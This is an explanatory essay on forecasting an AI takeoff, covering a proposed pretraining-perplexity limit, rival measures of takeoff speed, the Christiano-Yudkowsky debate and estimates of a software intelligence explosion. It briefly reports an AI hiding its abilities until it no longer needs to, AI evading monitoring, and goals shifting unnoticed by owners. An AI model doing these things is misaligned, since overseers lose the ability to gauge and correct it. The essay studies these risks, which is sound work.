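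OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, so we should track improvements in prediction. This is plausible, since following a proof helps to predict its next line. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

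Pachocki also published log-perplexity for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

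No point on the perplexity scale marks human ability, which makes it hard to set a limit "relative to people". In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even small language models predicted the next token better than humans did, years before AI could do most office work. Perplexity can show that one model predicts better than another, but deciding when AI becomes superintelligent requires another test.

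### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to using it as a limit.

The main problem with pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and being helpful. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

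OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on perplexity, despite being almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI had moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose a developer trained a model to assign a probability of one in a trillion to any token containing a Z. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, this would add almost 0.03 to the average loss, measured in natural logarithms. Cotra and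 Denain estimate that OpenAI's models improved by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so this trick would have hidden more than a year of progress. At the pace since February 2026, about 0.156 a year, it would hide around two months.

The remaining objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

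Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 60 bits to encode the same sentence. One splits it into 20 tokens and averages 3 bits per token, for a perplexity of 8. The other splits it into 30 tokens and averages 2 bits, for a perplexity of 4. The second seems far better because its perplexity is lower, even though both predict the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and so would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the bits by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, though the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

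As Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty and the neglect of later training. Pachocki adds that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove only an eighth. The size of a fall in log-perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how much more capable the model has become.

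Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan would keep the measure but add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure resembles the Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher tests, since it is based on AI's contribution to a company's research.

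## Choose a measure of how fast the transition goes

Forecasters call the transition to superintelligence a takeoff and measure its speed by the time between two milestones. Different forecasters choose different milestones, so two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether its takeoff is fast or slow.

### Four ways to time a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories leave out a takeoff of three weeks, but the vague start and end points are a bigger problem. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms slippery. She thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often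 mean a mild version of it, which makes their takeoff look longer. For example, a forecaster might expect AI that handles most office work in 2028, AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task in 2032, and superintelligence in 2033. The takeoff lasts five years if the office AI counts as human-level, and one year if it doesn't.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to watch the world economy instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The word "slow" misleads many people, because output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, roughly six times as fast as now. Christiano expects this order, and he also expects an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year one (41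 percent a year).

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. AI can therefore reach 20 percent before most firms have adopted it. Davidson estimates that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, because about half of output pays for labour and AI could do a fifth of that work. He admits that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach a lower threshold of 5 percent, and AI might already be transforming the world by the time it reached 50 percent.

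He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once it does it as well as a professional, but it can fully automate the task only if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. If ten million people work as bookkeepers and the available chips can run the equivalent of two million, AI can perform all of bookkeeping but automate only a fifth of it.

Davidson times the transition by the share of tasks AI could do, although that share is hard to measure and the tasks themselves change. He considered timing the rise in economic growth from 5 to 30 percent a year, which would be easier to measure, but AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held back its effect on output. He starts earlier than Bostrom because he thinks people disagree more about the period before human-level AI than about the period after it.

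Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI had automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then achieves in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also needs machines that do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all and think AI will only speed research up modestly or keep it from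 slowing down.

Her unit makes it easy to convert a lead in AI into a lead in other technology. If technology advanced 50 years per calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI could be 25 years ahead in weapons. For the same six months to produce a lead of two centuries, technology would have to advance 400 years per calendar year. But the unit is hard to apply to things people have never built, since nobody knows how long, say, molecular nanotechnology would take at the ordinary pace of progress.

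| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Unit | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Clock time | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | Start of a four-year doubling of world output | Start of the first one-year doubling | Order of the two events | The one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling is complete |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100 percent | Years | No fixed limit; his central estimate was about three years |
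| Cotra | AI automates the intellectual work of physical science and engineering | No fixed end | Years of ordinary progress per calendar year | Centuries of progress in months or less |

### What the four-year test detects

Christiano's test measures how fast the transition goes, though people often treat it as a way to tell smooth change from a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates speed from discontinuity. Progress is discontinuous if AI switches to a new growth mode, with a sudden step in its ability or in its rate of improvement. Progress can be fast without such a switch if a single hyperbola describes the whole path.

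A smooth hyperbola can pass or fail the test, depending on the growth exponent p. If p is 2, the four-year doubling ends four years before the equation reaches infinity and the one-year doubling starts two years before, so takeoff is slow. If p is 4, the one-year doubling starts about 14 months before infinity, about seven months before the four-year doubling ends, so takeoff is fast. The dividing line is p = 3. Davidson's measure doesn't depend on smoothness either. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares his forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises only slightly from one millimetre to the next but is still too steep to ski.

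Steady exponential growth in AI output can also produce a fast takeoff. In a simple model, world output is the sum of what AI and people produce, and people's output stays constant. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces about 1 percent as much as people, so world output almost doubles over those four years. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling and make takeoff slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. World output has then risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

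This is why some critics say that a slow takeoff might still look fast, because AI can improve steadily for years but add little to output until just before it dominates. Christiano did the tripling calculation himself and accepts that the result could be either a slow or a fast takeoff. He expects AI and people to make each other more productive for a time, which would raise output earlier. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

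A fast takeoff in this sense has few historical precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. It doubled again in the next 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 comes close, but it followed two centuries of decline, and output had already doubled within the 1,200 years before 1200.

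The evidence for both cases is thin. AI Impacts relied mostly on De Long's population-based estimates, as Hanson did. For the older case, it had to infer that output just before 10,000 BC was growing so slowly that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. A fast takeoff would apparently be the first in about 5,000 years, but the figures for ancient times are often a century or more apart, so they would miss any short burst of growth.

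### Christiano's case for continuous change

The dispute behind these measures is about what the world will look like shortly before superintelligence. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still extremely useful. Companies would already be using that one, so growth would be fast by the time the better one arrived. He also argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Chess programs, computers and ships all improved gradually. The argument holds only if usefulness rises in step with ability and people exploit each gain soon after it appears.

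Software has mostly followed this pattern. In a 2021 debate, Christiano judged that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex was not yet useful and expected a succession of slightly better ones. Many useful coding tools followed, and five years later it's hard to say whether a leading AI company would rather lose its engineers or its AI.

AI can now prove famous conjectures, but world output still grows about 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling of output may still come, but it will have to start from ordinary growth when AI is already superhuman in some fields.

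### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Christiano's opponent in that debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that superintelligence could be dangerous. Yudkowsky grants that some measure of progress may look smooth in hindsight, but doubts it will be one people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. OpenAI's perplexity figures also reveal little about ability, since they barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

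Yudkowsky also expects some thresholds to be real. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Over 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, while a factor of 1.001 grows it about 22,000-fold. He thinks a similarly tiny difference could separate an AI that runs out of ways to improve itself from one that never does. Astral Codex Ten objects that nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself, however slowly, is already past the threshold.

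Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans developed mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it could easily miss simple changes that would have greatly improved that skill. AI companies are constantly looking for useful abilities, so they should miss few such changes.

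The AI of 2026 only partly supports this. Companies have made the most progress on skills with clear feedback, such as programming and mathematical proof, and far less on judging research proposals. If that skill is all that automated research still lacks, a breakthrough in it could bring the kind of sudden change Yudkowsky expects.

Yudkowsky also argues that governments take years to approve new vehicles, medicines and buildings, so AI could become dangerous before it is allowed to do much of the economy's work. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously suggested that AI could end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. On this view, growth stays ordinary until very late, leaving no time for a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would predict ordinary growth in 2026 alongside AI that is superhuman at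 mathematics, but slow adoption for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet, because both expected steady progress until the point when Yudkowsky thinks the world will suddenly end. Christiano offered to bet that there was at least a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent, driven by automation, before 2045. Yudkowsky could have won that bet early only if the end of the world looked near.

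Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, for their bet. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but it was unclear whether this met the exact terms of the bet.

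If the forecasts are taken as 8 and 16 percent, a gold medal should double the weight one gives to Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Without one, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by about 10 percent. Christiano later wrote that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less than this, since neither man had thought carefully about the question. The research group Epoch AI goes further in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), pointing out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. In any case, the medal is evidence about how soon AI would reach a certain level, but provides little evidence about whether it got there by steps or by a leap.

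### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff rests on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The rate of progress is defined as the first divided by the second, so if a company doubles its research effort while the remaining problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same pace. Because this is a definition and its terms have no agreed units, it cannot be used to predict a date. The disagreement is entirely about how optimization power and recalcitrance would change.

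Bostrom expects optimization power to rise when AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and talent. It would rise faster still after "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall, because one last insight might make the rest of the system work, a new AI could read the whole internet, and its owners could buy far more hardware. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one.

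*Superintelligence 6* finds the argument weak. Reading the internet and buying more chips are gains that can be made only once, and developers will probably have made them before AI reaches human level. The guide has turned out to be right about reading, since language models learn from a vast body of text from the start. The guide also doubts that any project could get near crossover. It imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Doubling Google's pace would take about 1,400 such improvements. An AI that did most of a laboratory's research would be much closer to crossover, so how near a project gets depends on how much of the research AI does.

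### Hanson's case for many actors

Hanson doubts that any single project could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. In a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complains that Bostrom hardly mentions the problem in his 300-page book. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the question, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

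Hanson's doubts stem from his view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, AI improves through many small innovations, and no single firm is likely to make most of them.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gives much less than a 1 percent chance to a scenario in which one AI suddenly finds a far better way to improve itself and its goals change radically without its owners noticing. Part of his reasoning is that technical advances are rarely very large, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long. If an advance had a 10 percent chance of meeting each of these conditions, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all three in one case in 1,000. But a large advance in self-improvement would probably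 also be broad, which would make the chance closer to one in 100.

Hanson's premise about specialized tools has not held up well, because today's leading models are general, and one model can both write software and prove theorems. He also expected the first human-level AI to be a copy of a human brain, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His premise about many actors has held up better. Models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems at an olympiad, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026.

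However, a takeoff spread across many companies can still be fast. In the economy where AI's output adds to people's, a takeoff is fast by Christiano's test if AI's output more than triples each year, doubling in less than about seven and a half months. Hanson's extrapolation from past growth modes has world output doubling every one to two and a half weeks. That would be an extremely fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, even with no single winner.

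### Output as a yardstick

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts search, thinks that people give world output too much weight. He cares more about the point after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster, which could come years before economic growth rises. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would replace few workers, but a political faction or an army might still pay for its advice. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.

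He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not speed up markedly until about 1850. Christiano answered that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14 percent over the previous 500 years. This weakens the precedent and suggests that figures for the leading countries may give earlier warning than world figures.

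Output can also be insensitive to how good AI has become. In the two-task economy with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold gain in AI's task raises total output only slightly more than a tenfold gain does.

Christiano replies that people who reject output as a measure should propose a better one. He is willing to predict gradual change in revenue, in the jobs AI does or in benchmark scores, and he distrusts forecasts that nobody can check. Output can at least be defined precisely enough to settle a wager. *Growth bet* (2026), a set of terms for such a wager on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, uses official US figures for inflation-adjusted output per person. Growth counts only from the previous peak, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. The population includes only human beings, even if statisticians someday decide to count AI systems. The side that expects fast growth wins as soon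 as an official release shows it.

That makes output a good measure for claims about incomes or the size of the economy. Davidson's and Bostrom's measures are harder to apply, but either is more useful for claims about whether people will have time to test and control AI. This is because the danger Kokotajlo describes depends on what AI can do, and may not show in the growth figures until it is too late.

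### One path, timed four ways

In one hypothetical future, AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the start of year 1 and all of them at the end of year 9. Four days later, the AI finds a much better training method and becomes superintelligent. Governments let it into one industry at a time. World output grows 5 percent in year 10, then 10, 18, 25, 35 and 60 percent, and 110 percent in year 16. Physical technology makes three ordinary years' progress in year 10 and 30 years' progress in year 16.

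In a variation on this future, governments keep the same AI out of every industry and laboratory until the end of year 15, then allow it everywhere at once. Output grows 3 percent a year until then and 110 percent in year 16, when technology advances as much as it would in 200 ordinary years.

| Measure | Gradual approval | Sudden approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Four days: fast | Four days: fast |
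| Christiano | Output rises 2.2-fold in years 11 to 14, before it first doubles in one year: slow | Output rises 13 percent in the four years before it doubles in one: fast |
| Davidson | Nine years | Nine years |
| Cotra | From 3 to 30 years of progress per calendar year: slow | From 1 to 200: fast |

The transition in the first column is fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's. Both columns have the same machine and the same readings on the measures of ability, but people have six years to adjust to it in one future and almost none in the other. Christiano's and Cotra's measures show that difference. But under sudden approval, someone who watched only output or physical technology would not learn until year 16 that superintelligence had existed for six years.

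## Test whether AI research can speed itself up

The length of a takeoff depends largely on what happens when AI takes over improving AI. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could be short. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms keep AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays the same. AI companies will keep buying chips, but new chip factories take years to build, so it matters whether software progress could accelerate without new factories.

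Even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up. If the AI workforce doesn't grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, progress slows again after the first jump, although it may stay faster than today's for years.

### The condition for an explosion

In Jones's research equation, λ is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. Let A be the number of AI researchers one chip can run, and C the fixed number of chips. If AI does all the research, research effort is C × A, and the equation becomes

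dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, as Ord found, and progress accelerates when λ / β exceeds 1.

The ratio λ / β is r, the returns to software. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only if β times the growth rate of software equals λ times the growth rate of effort. Software then doubles r times while effort, and with it cumulative effort, doubles once. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the past, when people did the research, and apply it to a future in which AI does, without the much harder task of measuring λ and β separately. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, p is 1.1 and r is 1.2.

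A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same point without algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each needs only one and a half times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and the infinite series would finish in 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

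### How an explosion would look at first

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, that factor is 0.933. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8 and the factor is 1.07. The table gives the total time if the first doubling takes four months.

| Doublings | Software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
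| 5 | 32 times | 17 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| 20 | About a million times | 45 months | 80 months | 167 months |

After about a year, an explosion and a fizzle are less than two months apart, and nobody can measure software efficiency well enough to distinguish them that early. With r at 1.2, software reaches infinity in the equation after about 60 months, but halfway there it still takes more than two months to double.

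Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. That is perhaps as fast as AI improves today from software, chips and spending combined, and it would start from AI that could already do all the research. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than 5 days.

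Forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about dates, because the doubling factor depends on λ − β, which equals β × (r − 1). The same r therefore gives a faster acceleration when β is larger. Forethought's examples assume that researchers never duplicate one another's work, which sets λ at 1. An r of 1.2 then implies a β of 0.83, and ten doublings take 25 months instead of 30.

### Estimates from past research

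Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast a field's algorithms became more efficient with how fast its research effort grew. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and got an r of 1.4. The table lists this estimate with others, some of which come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

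| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | None given | Forethought |
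| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | None given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | None given | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and among the AI fields it is the most favourable to an explosion. But past gains in training efficiency are an imperfect measure of what the condition requires, so Forethought adjusts the figures several times. Including gains from better prompting and tools, which multiply those from better training methods, might double r. Software also gives AI new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones, and accounting for this might double r again. After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4.

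Forethought then cuts the range to 0.5 to 2, because all of these gains happened while researchers were getting more computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and they may also have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of computing. Neither source of progress would be available in the same way if the stock of chips stopped growing. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also cites a study of how quick and big an explosion would be, in which Davidson and Thomas Houlden make similar adjustments and put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

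The adjustments are judgment calls, and they change r by more than most of the estimates differ from 1. So the data suggest that r is near 1 but don't show whether it is above or below. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated in two ways whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers.

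Some evidence suggests that the reduction for a fixed stock of chips should be large. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain came from improvements that work equally well at every scale. The rest depended on training ever larger models. If this dependence is inherent to algorithms, software progress could nearly stall once the stock of chips stopped growing. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scales because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they would have reason to look for different ones.

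Even if r is high at first, it will eventually fall towards zero, as the software on a given set of chips becomes nearly as good as physics allows. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level. It notes that the first AI able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

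### Tadepalli's two conditions

All of these estimates treat software as a single quantity. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, objects that this implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and a million copies of a mediocre AI could do whatever a brilliant one could.

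Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks that depend on one another, and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that improving the work within a task is interchangeable with using less computing power for it.

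If a company's AI can do half of all research tasks, its human researchers can concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the company's total research can then never exceed about six times what the people could do alone, even if the AI costs nothing to run. If the AI learns to do 90 percent of the tasks, this limit rises to about 370 times. Making the AI more efficient brings the company closer to the limit, but the limit rises only if the AI can do more of the tasks.

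Now suppose that the company's chips can do the work of 4,000 researchers and that this capacity never grows. As the AI learns new tasks, the same capacity is spread over more of them. Total research can't exceed the work of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI learns, and in Jones's equation a fixed workforce can't keep growth steady.

An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

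efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is low, the remaining human tasks hold research back more, and capability has to grow faster to compensate. In the long run, acceleration depends only on the smaller of the two returns, so a high value for one can't offset a low value for the other.

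#### Measuring efficiency

Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, while the staff of leading AI companies doubles 1.24 times. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better chips. This estimate is the closest to what the model requires, but it comes from a small set of AI models over a short period. Used alone, it would give returns of 1.36, while Gundlach's estimate for improvements that work at every scale would give only 0.10.

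The choice of research input matters as much. The returns fall to 0.8 if computing power for experiments counts as an input, and rise above 4 if the right measure is research and engineering staff across the wider sector, which grew about 23 percent a year. The leading companies presumably benefit from some of that outside research, so counting only their own staff is hard to justify fully. The periods also don't match, since Tadepalli measures staff growth largely since late 2022, while some of the efficiency estimates begin in 2012.

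#### Measuring capability

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. It found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. From the distribution of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. On these figures, software alone doubles the ceiling on research about 4.3 times a year. Dividing that rate by the growth in staff gives returns of 3.45.

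This result is less secure than it looks, because the key distribution comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour instead reduces the returns to about 1.4. The method also assumes AI can do every task shorter than some limit and none longer, which may not be true of research. Choosing which of two ideas to pursue might take an expert ten minutes, yet the *TASTE* results suggest AI is worse at this than at programming jobs that take people many hours.

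#### What the simulations found

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of six inputs at random from a range based on published estimates.

| Returns | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

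Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent only efficiency falls short, in 7 percent only capability does, and in another 7 percent both do. The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and he says plainly that it is not the probability of an explosion. Because the main estimate is so close to the threshold, slightly different ranges would move the figure to either side of one half.

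His more reliable finding is that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better data on efficiency would also help most, because knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. Tadepalli concludes that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency gains first. At his main estimate, cutting the returns to efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough.

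The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. In the model, AI also never automates research completely. If AI could do every research task, the limit set by human work would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, which holds in 56 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli thinks that situation calls for a different model. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would also count that only as an efficiency gain, though other forecasters expect that skill to drive much of the acceleration.

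### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Forethought asks what will happen after AI has automated all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI already improves research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Such acceleration could begin before full automation, and might not follow even after it if the returns to research were too low.

They break the feedback into three steps and multiply their strengths. More research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI makes research more productive. For the first step, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about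 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

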